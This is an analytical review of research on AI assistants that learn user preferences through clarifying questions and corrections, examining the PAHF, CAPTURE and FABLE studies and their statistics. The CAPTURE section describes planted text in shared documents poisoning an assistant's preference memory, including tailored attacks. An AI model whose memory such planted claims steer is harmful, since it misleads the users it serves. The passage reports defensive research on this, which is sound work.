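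The algorithm's guarantee requires changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart. In the paper's simulations, the algorithm did well even when changes were closer together, although its advantage over rival methods narrowed when changes were frequent. The paper also tested gradual drift, comparing the algorithm with a method that gives old observations less weight. The algorithm did better when the drift was slow, but the weighting method did better in two of the three settings when it was fast. Gradual drift matters for assistants too, because PAHF's model covers only sudden switches and so leaves out a person who slowly loses interest in sweet drinks.

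An assistant may also be limited in how many questions it can ask. Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a player who may observe only B payoffs in T rounds. They prove that regret must be at least of order T/B^(1/3), with further factors for the number of options and the total amount of change. Halving that bound takes eight times as many observations. In the check-in calculation, doubling the number of questions is enough to halve the errors, because each answer is truthful and fully resolves the uncertainty, while payoffs are noisy.

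Li and Li also present an algorithm and prove that it comes close to this lower bound. Its tests for change follow an earlier method, MASTER, and Gerogiannis and colleagues report that MASTER's published proof contains an error. The lower bound has a separate proof, so it is the safer result to use.

### Ambiguity that corrections remove

If γ stays the same, the second proposition implies that errors on ambiguous rounds grow in proportion to T when the assistant asks no questions. But γ isn't a fixed property of the user. Like ambiguity itself, it depends on what the assistant already knows, including what it has learned from corrections.

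Suppose Kate's 1,000 requests concern 20 recurring matters, such as her morning drink and where her cups go. Each matter always has the same four options, and her preferences never change. An assistant that never asks will guess the first time each matter comes up, and if the four options are equally likely, it will guess wrong on about 15 of the 20. Kate corrects each wrong guess, and the assistant gets that matter right from then on. When a guess is right she says nothing, and a sensible assistant would treat her silence as evidence and repeat the choice. At most 20 of the 1,000 rounds are ambiguous, so γ is at most 0.02, and the assistant makes about 15 errors whether Kate keeps it for 1,000 rounds or 10,000.

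The proposition still holds in this case, because γT is only 20, but it doesn't imply that errors keep accumulating. An assistant could avoid the 15 early errors by asking 20 questions, which may or may not be worthwhile.

γ can stay at 0.2 over 1,000 rounds only if new requests keep being ambiguous in ways that past feedback can't settle. Kate might ask for a gift for a different friend each time, or tell the assistant to send a file to Sam when she knows two people called Sam and could mean either. The assistant can't use yesterday's correction to work out which Sam she means today. In such cases, errors do grow in proportion to T unless the assistant finds out more before it acts.

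This also makes the rows of the earlier table harder to compare. The table assumes γ = 0.2 for both the 205 errors without questions and the 55 with one question, but the two assistants would learn different things and face different numbers of ambiguous rounds. The table shows the effect of questions only for requests that are ambiguous regardless of what came before.

### Balanced questions and truthful answers

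The assumption behind m⁻ᵏ is stronger than it sounds, because a balanced question with four answers can rule out three quarters of the possibilities without cutting the chance of error to a quarter. Suppose Liam could want any of four screens and any of four software platforms, and each of the 16 combinations is equally likely and points to a different television. Before asking anything, the assistant would be wrong 15 times in 16. If it asks about the screen, Liam's answer leaves four combinations, so its best guess is still wrong three times in four. The assumption required the chance of error to fall to a quarter of its original value, or about 23%.

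If all 200 ambiguous rounds were like this, asking one question in each would leave 150 errors rather than the 50 that the formula predicts. A second question would remove them all, while the formula predicts that 12.5 would remain. But "Which one?" is enough to settle a simple choice among four drinks. The formula therefore overestimates how much the first question helps when a choice has several parts and underestimates it when a choice has one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that shopping can require a sequence of questions, but their limit of one question doesn't allow this.

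They also assume that answers are always truthful. Suppose instead that each answer is wrong 5% of the time, because Kate misunderstood or spoke too soon, and that any wrong answer leads to a wrong action. One question per ambiguous round then leaves about 58 errors instead of 50, and two leave about 31 instead of 12.5. A third question doesn't reduce errors further. Five questions, the number the theorem recommends for driving errors towards zero, leave about 45, because each extra question adds another chance of a wrong answer. An assistant could do better by using some of its questions to check earlier answers, but the bound doesn't account for such checking. It also doesn't count the harm to later rounds when a wrong answer goes into memory.

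### One correction per switch

The bound of K errors from drift similarly assumes that the assistant learns everything it needs until the next switch from one correction. This is plausible if a switch affects only Kate's usual drink, but in PAHF's household experiment, a switch replaces the user's whole outlook. One user, Alex, first wants herbal tea when drowsy and later wants energy drinks, while the storage preferences in the same data change from high shelves, for hygiene, to low ones, for easy access. The assistant can't learn about the shelves directly from a correction about the drink.

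If every switch affected nine categories and each needed its own correction, five switches could cause 45 errors instead of five. With one question per ambiguous round, the bound would rise from 55 to 95. Many of the preferences also have exceptions for particular situations, which could take further corrections, so it is not surprising that the hybrid still failed about three in ten household tests after practising with the changed users.

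In the shopping experiment, the assumption fails by design. When the assistant buys the wrong television, the simulated user identifies the feature that made it unacceptable but not the right product. The data includes six types of screen panel, so if the user rejects one, the assistant still has to find out which of the other five the user would accept.

A partial correction can still be useful. Once the assistant learns that its note about panels is wrong, it no longer trusts the note, so the next request for a television is ambiguous and it has a reason to ask. The correction reveals that the preference has changed and the question finds the new one, so both channels help fix the same error. The theorem doesn't account for this benefit because it simply adds the errors from the two sources.

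All of this assumes that the user corrects every error. If Kate corrected only half of the wrong drinks, each switch would cause two errors on average instead of one, and a mistaken correction could add more.

### What "necessary" can mean here

Liang and colleagues call corrections necessary under preference drift. This is true of PAHF, which asks only when it perceives ambiguity. If a preference changes and PAHF perceives no ambiguity, it won't ask, so it needs a correction to detect the change. The claim is too strong for assistants in general. They all need some evidence of change even when they have no doubts, but they can get it by asking on a schedule. Corrections are usually the easiest way to get this evidence, provided that users notice errors and say what they want instead.

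The claim that questions are necessary under ambiguity holds up better, but it applies in fewer cases than it seems to. A correction can't prevent the error that prompted it, so only information that arrives before the action can help in that round. But the assistant might get that information without asking, for example by checking Kate's calendar to see which Sam she means. And if the same matters keep coming up, an assistant that doesn't ask questions makes only a limited number of errors, all of them early. Its errors grow without limit only if new ambiguities keep arising.

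## How did the hybrid compare with single-channel assistants?

The proofs describe an idealized assistant, so Liang and colleagues also tested PAHF on simulated users to see how much each channel contributes in practice. They compared the hybrid with question-only and correction-only versions and with one that kept no memory between tasks.

The hybrid scored highest in every test, but the correction-only assistant scored nearly as well each time. Questions mainly prevented mistakes during the learning phases, and the test scores don't include those mistakes.

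### The household and the shop

The household experiment had 40 users, each played by a language model that followed a written profile with a default preference and a list of exceptions. One user, Alex, usually drinks black coffee but wants ice-cold water when dehydrated. The requests leave the right choice open and often mention the user's situation, as in "I'm drowsy, could you bring me something to drink?" Liang and colleagues made the preferences unusual so that an assistant couldn't succeed by common sense alone.

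They produced drift by writing a second version of each profile that reversed the reasoning behind the user's preferences. For example, Alex switches from herbal tea to energy drinks when drowsy because of a new belief in stimulation instead of rest.

The shopping experiment had 20 users and ten kinds of product, each with three features. A laptop's features, for example, are its form factor, charging adapter type and webcam position. Each user's profile sorts the possible values of every feature into preferred, acceptable and disliked. The assistant sees three products and can buy one or none.

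Each product has three features, and a single disliked feature rules it out. In one of the prompt's examples, simplified to two features, Noah wants a camera with a particular sensor and a Canon EF mount. One camera has the right mount but the wrong sensor, and the other two have neither feature, so the assistant should buy nothing. The experiment includes many such near-misses, in which a product has features the user likes very much and one that disqualifies it.

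Under this rule, the answer to a question doesn't reveal everything the user would accept. If the assistant asks Liam which television platform he wants, he names his favourite, though he might accept two others. The assistant may then reject a television he would have been happy with. Corrections, which come from a simple program, name only the offending feature, so they don't reveal which alternatives he would accept either.

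In shopping, Liang and colleagues created drift by randomly reshuffling the values of every feature, so a user could come to dislike a screen they used to prefer, or the reverse.

### Learning, testing and starting again

The experiment had four phases. In the first, the assistants started with empty memories and went through a set of practice tasks five times. Versions with a clarification channel could ask at most one question per task, and versions with a correction channel could learn from the user's response to a mistake. In the second phase, the assistants took a test with the same users but different requests and scenes. They could not ask questions and received no corrections, so they relied only on their notes.

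The third phase repeated the first phase's practice tasks, with the same requests and available items. The preferences had changed, so the right answers were different. The fourth phase was another test without feedback, now on the new preferences.

Each household user had 30 tasks per phase (1,200 in total), and each shopping user had 45 (900 in total). A household user therefore went through 150 practice rounds before each test.

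The test tasks were new, but some were very close to the practice tasks. In the transcripts with Avery, the practice request is "Could you bring me my favourite drink?" and the test request is "I'd like my favorite drink, please." The same four items are available, except that the iced tea is now an "iced beverage". A test like this mostly measures whether the assistant has kept the right note and can find it, and less whether it can apply a preference to an unfamiliar situation.

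### Test scores

The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each assistant completed correctly, with the uncertainty that Liang and colleagues report.

| Test | No memory | Question-only | Correction-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, before drift | 32.3 ± 0.4 | 54.1 ± 1.1 | 67.9 ± 1.5 | 70.5 ± 1.7 |
| Household, after drift | 44.8 ± 0.5 | 35.7 ± 1.0 | 68.3 ± 1.2 | 68.8 ± 1.3 |
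| Shopping, before drift | 27.8 ± 0.2 | 34.4 ± 0.5 | 38.9 ± 0.5 | 41.3 ± 0.8 |
| Shopping, after drift | 27.0 ± 0.4 | 56.0 ± 0.7 | 66.9 ± 0.8 | 70.3 ± 1.1 |

The harm from lacking corrections was clearest in the household results after drift. The question-only assistant scored 9.1 points below the assistant with no memory, so its outdated notes were worse than having none. The two assistants that received corrections scored about 33 points higher than the question-only assistant.

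More surprisingly, the question-only assistant was already 13.8 points behind the correction-only assistant in the household before any preferences had changed. According to the theory, questions should help most when preferences are stable and the problem is ambiguity.

The exceptions in the users' profiles may be part of the reason. If Alex answers a question by naming black coffee, the question-only assistant has a matching note and may also bring coffee when Alex is drowsy or dehydrated. The correction-only assistant makes the same mistake, but Alex corrects it and has several chances to do so over five rounds of practice. Corrections can also repair a note that the software has merged badly, while the question-only assistant can't discover the problem.

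The tests also put the clarification channel at a disadvantage. In everyday use, an assistant that found no relevant note could ask a question, and the answer would help with the current task. Assistants can't ask questions during the tests, so clarification can raise a test score only through notes saved during practice. This restriction affects corrections less, because they come too late to help with the current task anyway.

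### How much do questions add?

The hybrid beat the correction-only assistant by 2.6 points in the household before drift and by 0.5 points after. In shopping, it led by 2.4 points before drift and 3.4 points after. For a user with 30 household test tasks, even the larger household lead amounts to less than one extra success. For a shopper with 45 tasks, the leads amount to between one and two extra successes.

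Corrections alone account for most of the improvement. In the household, the correction-only assistant achieved 93% of the hybrid's gain over the no-memory score before drift and 98% after. In shopping, it achieved 82% and 92%.

Whether the remaining lead is more than chance depends on the uncertainties. Liang and colleagues describe the shading around their learning curves as standard error, which measures how much an average would vary if they repeated the experiment. The ± figures in the table are presumably standard errors too. If so, and if the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For the household before drift, this gives

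√(1.5² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.3 points

The lead of 2.6 is only slightly larger than that. After drift, the lead of 0.5 is much smaller than its standard error of 1.8. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they treat it as real, and both household leads are well short of that. Both shopping leads are large enough, at about 2.5 standard errors each.

These standard errors probably leave out variation between users. If the 900 shopping tests were a random sample of all the purchases that users might request, a score of 38.9% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The table gives 0.5, which would make sense if it came from running the same tasks several times. It would then indicate how much the score might change in another run with these 20 users, but not with 20 different ones.

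### Fewer mistakes during practice

Asking questions helped most at the start. In the first learning phase, the two assistants that could ask succeeded substantially more often on their first attempts than the two that couldn't. This is expected, because an assistant with empty notes has to guess unless it asks. The correction-only assistant then improved steeply with practice.

Liang and colleagues capture this early advantage with a measure they call average cumulative personalization error. If PEₛ is the share of tasks the assistant got wrong in practice round s, the measure after t rounds is

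ACPEₜ = (PE₁ + PE₂ + … + PEₜ)/t

As an invented example, suppose a correction-only assistant gets 70% of its tasks wrong in the first round, then 45%, 35%, 32% and 30% in the next four, while a hybrid gets 45%, 38%, 33%, 31% and 30% wrong. Both finish at 30%, so a test at the end might show no difference between them. But over the five rounds, the correction-only assistant averages 42.4% errors and the hybrid averages 35.4%. For a household user with 150 practice tasks, the hybrid would make about ten fewer wrong actions.

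In the experiment, the hybrid generally had the lowest cumulative error in the first learning phase and consistently had the lowest in the third. Its advantage after drift can't have been large, though, because Liang and colleagues report that the success curves of the hybrid and the correction-only assistant nearly overlap in the third phase, and cumulative error is the running average of the failures on those curves. This fits what happened with Avery, where both assistants relied on the same outdated note and needed a correction.

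How much the hybrid's early advantage matters depends on how people use the assistant. Few people would make the same 30 requests five times, so the first round, where its advantage is largest, is the closest to ordinary use. The five-round average understates that advantage for someone who makes each request once. But someone who keeps an assistant for years may care little about a few extra mistakes in the first week.

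A third measure, feedback frequency, is the share of tasks in which the user gave any feedback, whether an answer or a correction. A task with both counts only once. Suppose Kate makes ten new requests. A correction-only assistant that guesses three right needs seven corrections, for a feedback frequency of 70%. A hybrid that asks about all ten has a frequency of 100%, whether it then gets every task right or makes two mistakes that Kate has to correct. The measure shows that the question-only assistant rarely asked anything after drift, but it can't show whether the hybrid saved users effort, because it counts a quick answer the same as dealing with a wrong purchase.

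### Other models and another memory store

Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment in three variations. In the main runs, GPT-4o served as the assistant and played the users. In one variation, the newer GPT-4.1 served as the assistant, and in another it played the users. The third kept GPT-4o in both roles but stored the notes in FAISS, software for fast similarity searches, instead of a simple SQLite database.

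Each cell below gives the hybrid's score first and the correction-only assistant's second.

| Variation | Household, before drift | Household, after drift | Shopping, before drift | Shopping, after drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 70.5 / 67.9 | 68.8 / 68.3 | 41.3 / 38.9 | 70.3 / 66.9 |
| FAISS memory store | 68.0 / 66.9 | 68.2 / 66.6 | 39.4 / 39.2 | 70.8 / 65.9 |
| GPT-4.1 as assistant | 82.3 / 81.3 | 78.8 / 77.1 | 38.3 / 36.0 | 67.4 / 66.6 |
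| GPT-4.1 as users | 73.5 / 66.3 | 68.3 / 67.8 | 39.3 / 39.1 | 67.9 / 66.2 |

The hybrid is ahead in all 16 comparisons, by an average of two points. The comparisons reuse the same users and tasks, so they aren't independent, but a lead this consistent is unlikely to be pure chance. The size of the lead is much less certain, since it ranges from 0.2 to 7.2 points across comparisons.

The FAISS runs nearly repeat the main experiment, since the two stores use the same rules for finding notes and differ mainly in speed. Yet the hybrid's lead in shopping before drift, which had looked statistically reliable in the main runs, fell from 2.4 points to 0.2, while its lead after drift grew from 3.4 to 4.9.

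In the household, switching the assistant to GPT-4.1 raised the scores of the two assistants that received corrections by 9 to 13 points, far more than adding questions did. The question-only assistant gained nothing, scoring 52.8% before drift and 35.1% after, so a better model didn't make up for missing corrections. In shopping, GPT-4.1 made little difference or lowered scores slightly.

The largest lead, 7.2 points, came when GPT-4.1 played the household users. The question-only assistant also did better than usual in that test, scoring 57.8%, but after drift it dropped to 30.4%, below its score in the main runs. Perhaps GPT-4.1 gave fuller answers, which would have led to better notes at first and more misleading ones later, but the test scores alone can't confirm this.

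### Scores that need explaining

A few of the results look odd, and Liang and colleagues don't explain them. In the household, the no-memory assistant's score rose from 32.3% to 44.8% after drift, and it rose similarly in every variation. This assistant keeps no notes, so it can't have learned anything. The second test must have been easier for an assistant that guesses.

The way the profiles changed may explain this. The original preferences were unusual by design, and reversing an unusual preference can produce an ordinary one. For example, when drowsy, the original Alex wants herbal tea and the new Alex wants a stimulating drink, which is probably what someone would guess without knowing Alex.

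This makes it risky to compare scores before and after drift. The hybrid scored 70.5% in the household before drift and 68.8% after, but its recovery may be less complete than it looks if the second test was easier. Its lead over the no-memory assistant shrank from 38.2 points to 24. Comparing assistants on the same test avoids this problem.

The shopping results are stranger, because the question-only assistant rose from 34.4% to 56% after drift, when its notes should have been out of date. Its success rate improved very little during the third phase, so it was presumably doing well from the moment preferences changed. The hybrid and the correction-only assistant also rose, by 28 or 29 points.

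One possible explanation is that buying nothing became the right answer much more often. The third phase reused the products from the first, which Liang and colleagues presumably chose with the original preferences in mind. After the reshuffle, a product would be acceptable only if all three of its features happened to suit the new preferences. Suppose half the values of each feature are acceptable. A product is then acceptable with probability (1/2)³, or 1/8, and the chance that all three products are unacceptable is (7/8)³, or about 67%. If the final test worked the same way, an assistant that always refused to buy would score about 67%.

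The prompt tells the assistant to buy nothing unless every feature matches, so an assistant with outdated or incomplete notes might often refuse and be right for the wrong reason. The no-memory results are consistent with this. With GPT-4.1 as the assistant, the no-memory score in shopping fell from 24.6% to 14.9%, well below the 25% expected from choosing among four options at random. That would happen if the assistant usually bought something when it should have bought nothing.

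This explanation is a guess, and the share of one half is only an illustration. Anyone with the test data could check the explanation by counting how often buying nothing is correct. If it is correct about two thirds of the time, the hybrid's 70.3% after drift would be barely better than always buying nothing, which needs no memory, and the shopping scores would be weak evidence that any of the assistants had adapted.

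To show how well the correction-only assistant recovered from drift in the household, the paper's text also mistakenly cites scores from before the drift, 67.9% against the hybrid's 70.5%. The results table gives the correct scores after drift, 68.3% and 68.8%, so the hybrid's lead was 0.5 points rather than 2.6. The mistake doesn't affect the ranking.

### Limits of the comparison

The users were simulated and more cooperative than people tend to be. They answered the assistant's questions, noticed its mistakes and responded to them. This probably favours both clarification and correction, but it may favour correction more, because a real user can easily let a small mistake pass without comment.

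Preferences also changed more drastically than they usually do in real life. Every user's preferences changed in every category at the same moment, and users then repeated their earlier requests. If only one of a user's nine household categories had changed, and the tasks were spread evenly, outdated notes would have affected about one test in nine. The question-only assistant would still have trailed the correction-only one, as it did before the change, but it would probably not have done worse than an assistant with no memory.

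A partial change could be harder in another way, because the assistant can't safely distrust all its notes after a few corrections, as it can when every note is wrong. If one note in nine is wrong, it has to replace that note and leave the others alone. The experiment doesn't test this, because it never changes only some of the preferences.

None of the four assistants made scheduled checks of its notes like those in the earlier calculation. All of a user's preferences changed together, so asking "Still tea?" once early in the third phase could have revealed that the notes were unreliable. A question-only assistant with regular check-ins might therefore have done much better.

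Testing an assistant that received each user's full profile would also have helped. Even the hybrid failed almost six in ten shopping tests before drift, and we can't tell from the scores how many failures came from missing notes and how many from poor reasoning with good notes. Liang and colleagues suspect that reasoning is part of the problem. They deliberately made the tasks hard and the feedback sparse, and they argue that a sufficiently capable model should be able to work out the preferences.

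The models are old by the standards of late 2026. Besides GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Liang and colleagues used only Llama 4 Scout, which simulated the users in some additional runs. No revised version of the paper seems to have appeared. The project page repeats the original scores, and *HyperHarness* (2026), a later paper on personalized agents, cites the preprint.

Nobody seems to have rerun the four-way comparison with newer models either. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused the household and shopping tasks in *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, but tested different assistants, scored them differently and kept preferences fixed. The jump in household scores with GPT-4.1 suggests that a current model would do better on the household tasks. It is unclear whether the hybrid's lead would grow or disappear, because a stronger model might ask better questions but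 might also learn more from each correction.

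## Do other hybrid designs show the same pattern?

In PAHF, corrections accounted for most of the improvement in test scores, while questions mainly prevented early mistakes. That result comes from one design and two sets of simulated users. The ideal check would be to test another hybrid once without its questions and once without its corrections, changing nothing else. Researchers have built other assistants that combine questions and corrections, but with different aims, and many of their experiments cover only part of this comparison.

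### Recommenders that ask questions

Recommender systems combined questions with learning from mistakes years before PAHF. A standard recommender uses people's past clicks and ratings to predict what they will like, and a conversational one can also ask them. *Estimation-Action-Reflection* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2020) describes a conversational recommender that helps users find music or local businesses. On each turn, it either asks about an attribute, such as whether the user would like classical music, or recommends a list of items. The conversation ends when the user accepts an item or gives up.

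The system scores each item for a user as

ŷ = uᵀv + Σᵢ vᵀpᵢ

Here u, v and pᵢ are lists of numbers representing the user, the item and each attribute the user has asked for in this conversation. The first term estimates how well the item suits the user's general taste, and the second how well it fits the answers so far. If the user rejects a list, the system updates its scoring model using the listed items as examples of what this user doesn't want. A separate policy chooses between asking and recommending, based partly on how evenly each attribute would divide the remaining items and how likely the user is to want that attribute.

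In this setting, a bad recommendation takes one turn, the same as a question. The system can therefore find out what someone wants by guessing, which would be a poor strategy for an assistant that spends money or sends messages. A rejection also contains less information than Kate's corrections, because the user doesn't name the item they wanted. Questions and rejections both address ambiguity here, since the conversation is too short for the user's goal to change.

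Lei and colleagues simulated conversations from records of Yelp and LastFM users. Their system found suitable items more often and in fewer turns than CRM, an earlier conversational recommender. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either channel, because Lei and colleagues also trained their scoring model to rank the items that match the user's answers so far, which CRM's training did not do. The simulated conversations used fixed templates, so neither side could misunderstand the other.

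### A change of mind or a passing remark?

PAHF takes most corrections at face value. The system in *CAPTURE* first checks whether a new statement should change its memory. In the earlier example, the sudden request for short summaries might reflect a change of mind or apply only to standups, but it could also be sarcasm after a long answer, or text that someone else planted in a document the assistant read.

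CAPTURE handles each new message, document or tool result in two steps. A small language model first extracts any claim about the user's preferences, along with its source, its scope and how long it is likely to hold. About seven in ten of these inputs contain no such claim, so the model also has to learn when to extract nothing.

A second trained component, called the gate, then assigns probabilities to six possible actions:

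- keep the existing note unchanged
- add a new note
- narrow the existing note to a particular setting
- revise the existing note
- quarantine the claim
- ask the user

A quarantined claim stays in the store, but the assistant can't use it. If no further evidence supports the claim within about 14 days, the software removes it.

The gate also accounts for how much time has passed. If someone sends forty messages in an afternoon and then nothing for nine days, the assistant should give little weight to a wish that concerned only that afternoon. CAPTURE sorts its notes into stable, contextual and transient ones, and its confidence in each type fades at a different rate. At the fixed base rates, confidence halves in about 69 days for a stable note, a week for a contextual one and a day and a half for a transient one. A learned component then adjusts these rates.

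CAPTURE replaces a stable note only after the user makes two convincing statements in separate sessions, or three in the same session. If Kate's taste for tea were a stable note, telling the assistant once that she now prefers coffee wouldn't replace it. PAHF's theorem assumes that one correction repairs the memory after each switch. CAPTURE deliberately departs from this assumption so that a single sentence can't replace a stable note about the user.

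### The threshold for asking

CAPTURE asks the user when the gate's probabilities are spread widely enough across the six actions. It measures the spread by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of action i. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability, and reaches its maximum of about 1.79 when all six are equally likely. The assistant asks when H is above 1.24. These invented cases show how the rule works:

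| Gate's probabilities | Entropy | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Revise 90%, the other five 2% each | 0.49 | Revises the note |
| Revise 50%, narrow 50% | 0.69 | Picks one without asking |
| Revise 40%, narrow 30%, quarantine 20%, keep 10% | 1.28 | Asks |

The middle case is odd because the assistant has a one in two chance of choosing the wrong action and still doesn't ask. Even a three-way tie wouldn't prompt a question, since its entropy is 1.10 and the threshold is 1.24. The developers chose that threshold so that the assistant would ask in at most one of every twelve interactions on their validation data. It limits interruptions, but it doesn't directly measure how likely or how serious a mistake would be.

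The paper's theoretical result uses a different rule and a simplified problem, in which an assistant only decides whether a claim is a genuine change or a planted one. *CAPTURE* proves that if the assistant looks only at when a claim arrived and through which channel, its rates of accepting planted claims and rejecting genuine changes must add up to at least 1 − δ. Here δ measures how much the two kinds of claim differ in timing and source, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. Even a cleverer rule needs more information to get below this limit, and asking is one way to obtain it.

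Let e be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, κ (kappa) the cost of a question, and ε the chance that the user's answer is wrong. If a mistake costs 1, acting on the best guess costs e on average, while asking and following the answer costs κ + ε. The assistant should therefore ask when

κ + ε < e

If κ + ε is lower than the average error of the best rule that can't ask, even asking every time is better than never asking.

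In the benchmark data, the estimated δ was about 0.34, so a rule based on timing and source would be wrong at least 33% of the time if genuine and planted claims were equally common. The simulated users' answers were wrong 8% of the time, and the estimated penalty for delaying a response by one question was 0.094. The sum of these two figures, 0.174, is well below 0.33, which suggests that asking is often worthwhile. *CAPTURE* offers this comparison only as an illustration, because the penalty and the error rate are on different scales.

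The proof also requires that planted text can't influence the user's answer. The result is partly true by definition, because the paper's criteria for a genuine change include whether the user expresses or confirms it, and the question is a request for that confirmation.

### What CAPTURE's questions added

The main test used 480 conversations of up to 20 turns each, from 96 simulated users. One experiment removed only the questions from CAPTURE. Another gave StateMem, which normally asks no questions, the same question budget as CAPTURE. StateMem is a simpler memory system that replaces any note contradicted by a newer claim.

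| Measure | CAPTURE without questions | CAPTURE with questions | StateMem without questions | StateMem with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine updates the assistant followed | 79.9% | 83.5% | 81.5% | 82.4% |
| Planted claims that affected a response | 16.5% | 11.5% | 34.8% | 30.5% |
| Average regret after a change | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Questions helped both systems follow genuine updates, by 3.6 points in CAPTURE and 0.9 in StateMem. The test contained 132 genuine updates, so CAPTURE followed about five more per run and StateMem about one more. These gains are small, like the hybrid's lead over the correction-only version of PAHF, although the measures differ. Questions did more to keep out planted claims, which PAHF's experiments didn't include.

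StateMem may have gained less because it chose its questions less well. Of CAPTURE's questions, 79% came at moments that called for one (precision), and CAPTURE asked at 70% of all such moments (recall). StateMem's precision was 56% and its recall 47%. CAPTURE asked in 7.8% of interactions, so in 1,000 interactions it would ask about 78 questions, about 16 of them unnecessary, and miss about 26 moments when it should have asked. The program that generated the conversations also decided which moments called for a question, so these figures don't show whether real users would have welcomed the questions.

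These experiments isolate the effect of clarification, but not of learning from later feedback. *CAPTURE* has no version that asks questions and ignores what the user says later. Such a version would make little sense, because the assistant asks about new information that may be unreliable, and without incoming claims it would have nothing to ask about. In PAHF, the assistant instead asks when it has no information about a preference. The 3.6 points therefore measure how much questions help an assistant interpret later feedback, not how well questions could replace it.

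CAPTURE's caution also makes it follow slightly fewer genuine updates than a simple memory that favours recent statements, which followed 85.7%. But the simple memory stored 41.2% of the harmless remarks that shouldn't have changed anything, such as sarcasm and typing errors, compared with 8.9% for CAPTURE. More than half of the planted claims also affected the simple memory's responses. An assistant that sees only its owner's sincere corrections might do better with the simple memory. If it also reads shared documents, the extra checks are easier to justify, though CAPTURE's protection is limited. The share of planted claims that affected CAPTURE's responses rose from 11.5% to 24.7% when an attacker could study the released system and tailor the planted text to it.

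Two further tests used histories that CAPTURE's own generator hadn't produced. HorizonBench covers 360 simulated users whose preferences change over about six months. It doesn't allow questions, so CAPTURE quarantined any claim it would have asked about. CAPTURE resolved 72% of contradictions, against 65% for StateMem and 58% for the simple memory that favours recent statements, so much of its advantage on contradictions doesn't depend on asking questions. When the task was only to update a belief, CAPTURE scored 78% and the simple memory scored 79%.

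The other test involved 40 people, who used an ordinary assistant without a lasting memory for two to three weeks and labelled the preferences that the software extracted from their conversations. The researchers then replayed these histories to CAPTURE and the other systems. Participants rated CAPTURE's responses 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for StateMem. When CAPTURE asked a question during the replay, the software answered from the participant's labels, so the answers always matched the labels and no participant had to answer a question. The ratings therefore don't show whether participants would have found the questions worthwhile.

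### Learning when each user wants to be asked

CAPTURE applies one threshold to everyone, while FABLE learns a separate policy for each user. Jin and colleagues tested FABLE on PAHF's household and shopping tasks. For every request, FABLE chooses how the assistant should use its memory, get missing information (for example, by asking the user) and respond. It then receives a single score between −1 and 1 for all three choices together.

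It models the expected score of an action *a* in context *c* as

E[y] = b(c, a) + φ(c, a)ᵀθ − λ·cost(c, a)

The first term, b, is a default score shared by all users. The list of numbers θ (theta) represents how this user's preferences differ from the default, and φ (phi) describes the action in terms of its parts. The last term subtracts the action's cost, weighted by λ.

FABLE learns faster because it describes actions by their parts. On the PAHF tasks, it chooses from five memory options, six ways of getting information and six ways of responding, which makes 180 combinations. If Kate gives a low score after an unnecessary question, FABLE lowers its estimate for other combinations that include a question, so it doesn't have to try them all.

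FABLE also keeps track of how uncertain it is about θ. In each round, it draws a plausible value of θ at random and picks the action that would be best if that value were correct. This method, called Thompson sampling, makes FABLE sometimes try options it is unsure about. Before it chooses, a separate filter removes any action that breaks a fixed rule. If a rule requires the assistant to confirm bank transfers, it can't learn to skip that step, even if Kate dislikes questions.

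FABLE uses feedback after one action to decide whether to ask before the next. Jin and colleagues prove that its regret over n rounds grows roughly with √n, so its average loss per round shrinks as n grows. But the proof assumes that θ stays fixed, so the guarantee no longer applies if Kate starts wanting more control after a message goes out too early.

In the PAHF experiments, 20 simulated users with fixed preferences each went through 30 rounds. FABLE learned during 80% of the rounds, and Jin and colleagues tested it on the rest. Each question reduced the reward by 0.08 and each correction by 0.15. If only these penalties mattered, a question would be worthwhile only if it had at least a 53% chance of preventing a correction. But the reward also depended on the quality of the result, so preventing a mistake was worth more than the 0.15 saved.

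| Version | Household reward | Household success | Shopping reward | Shopping success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no learning | 0.32 | 5.5% | −0.59 | 7.7% |
| Learning without splitting actions into parts | 0.59 | 2.3% | 0.46 | 1.0% |
| FABLE without initial preferences | 0.65 | 5.2% | 0.44 | 8.2% |
| FABLE without costs | 0.58 | 7.8% | 0.42 | 2.3% |
| Full FABLE | 0.62 | 7.8% | 0.52 | 13.3% |

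The full version did better than the fixed rule on every measure, but its other advantages were less consistent. It normally starts with some information about the user's preferences, but in the household it earned a higher reward without that information. Taking costs into account didn't improve household success, although it helped in shopping. A high reward didn't always mean the assistant succeeded more often, as the second row shows.

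FABLE's success rates are low. Picking at random among PAHF's four options would be right a quarter of the time, so FABLE's measure must require something different, and its scores can't be compared with PAHF's. Jin and colleagues also don't report how much results vary between repeated runs, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret.

FABLE chose the right way of getting information in 32.2% of household rounds and 30.5% of shopping rounds, compared with 26.5% and 28.2% for the fixed rule. This measures more directly whether FABLE learned when to ask, but the gains are modest and cover all six options, of which asking the user is only one. In the household, FABLE was worse than the fixed rule at choosing how to use memory (18.2% against 33.7%). The experiments didn't test a version without the ability to ask, so they can't show how much questions contributed.

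### Stated preferences and later feedback

Jin and colleagues came closer to removing the correction channel in their main experiment, which used a customer-service benchmark called tau2-bench. Some simulated customers preferred concise answers, and others wanted more guidance. FABLE received the customer's preference at the start and then learned from scores over 20 tasks. The experiment also included a "frozen" version that kept the starting information but did not learn from the scores, and a version that could learn but had no starting information.

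The full system scored 0.72 out of 1 for matching the preferred style. It scored 0.69 without later learning and 0.55 without the starting information. Removing either one had no clear effect on how many tasks the assistant completed. Information from before the first task therefore mattered much more here than later feedback, the opposite of what the PAHF test scores suggest.

The difference probably comes from the experiment's design. The starting information was accurate, the preferences never changed, and there were only two kinds of customer to tell apart, so later feedback could add little. PAHF's users had dozens of preferences, many with exceptions, and all of them changed halfway through. A hybrid's later feedback should matter more when the initial answers are incomplete or go out of date.

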